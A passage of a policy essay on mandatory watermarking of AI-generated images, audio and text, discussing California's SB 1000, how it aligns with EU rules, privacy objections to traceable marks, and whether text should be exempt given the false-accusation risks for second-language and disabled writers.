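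Regulators have a practical reason to prefer general marking, because an AI system has to mark a picture when it makes it, before anyone knows whether the picture will be used for a joke or a fraud. If small companies were exempt, fraudsters could also use their systems to avoid marking. SB 1000 therefore dropped the threshold of one million monthly users, and the state Senate passed the bill by 33 votes to 1. The California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes a statement in which the chairs of the EU working group on marking described the California and EU rules as aligned.

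For images and audio, these positions are closer than they seem. Most civil-society objections concern marks that can be traced to a person, while regulators mainly need to know which system made the content. A general mark without personal data would largely satisfy both sides, but a unique identifier that the provider could match to an account would not. Speech aids would still need separate treatment, because even a mark that names only the tool can reveal something private about the person using it.

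The disagreement over text is harder to settle. Access Now considers text poorly suited to watermarking. Google's later test on Gemini users weakens its claim that marking lowers writing quality, but its points about short and reworded texts still hold. California's committee likewise found it "far less clear" how to watermark text than images and video. Exempting text would spare the woman with the Portuguese letter a mark that gives readers little information about her honesty. AI companies could still watermark their text voluntarily to filter their training data.

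The best argument against an exemption is that teachers would keep looking for AI use. Without watermarks, they would rely on style-based detectors or their own impressions, which can spread false accusations less evenly across writers than a watermark test does. An exemption would therefore help second-language and disabled writers who use AI, but it could put those who don't at greater risk of false accusations.
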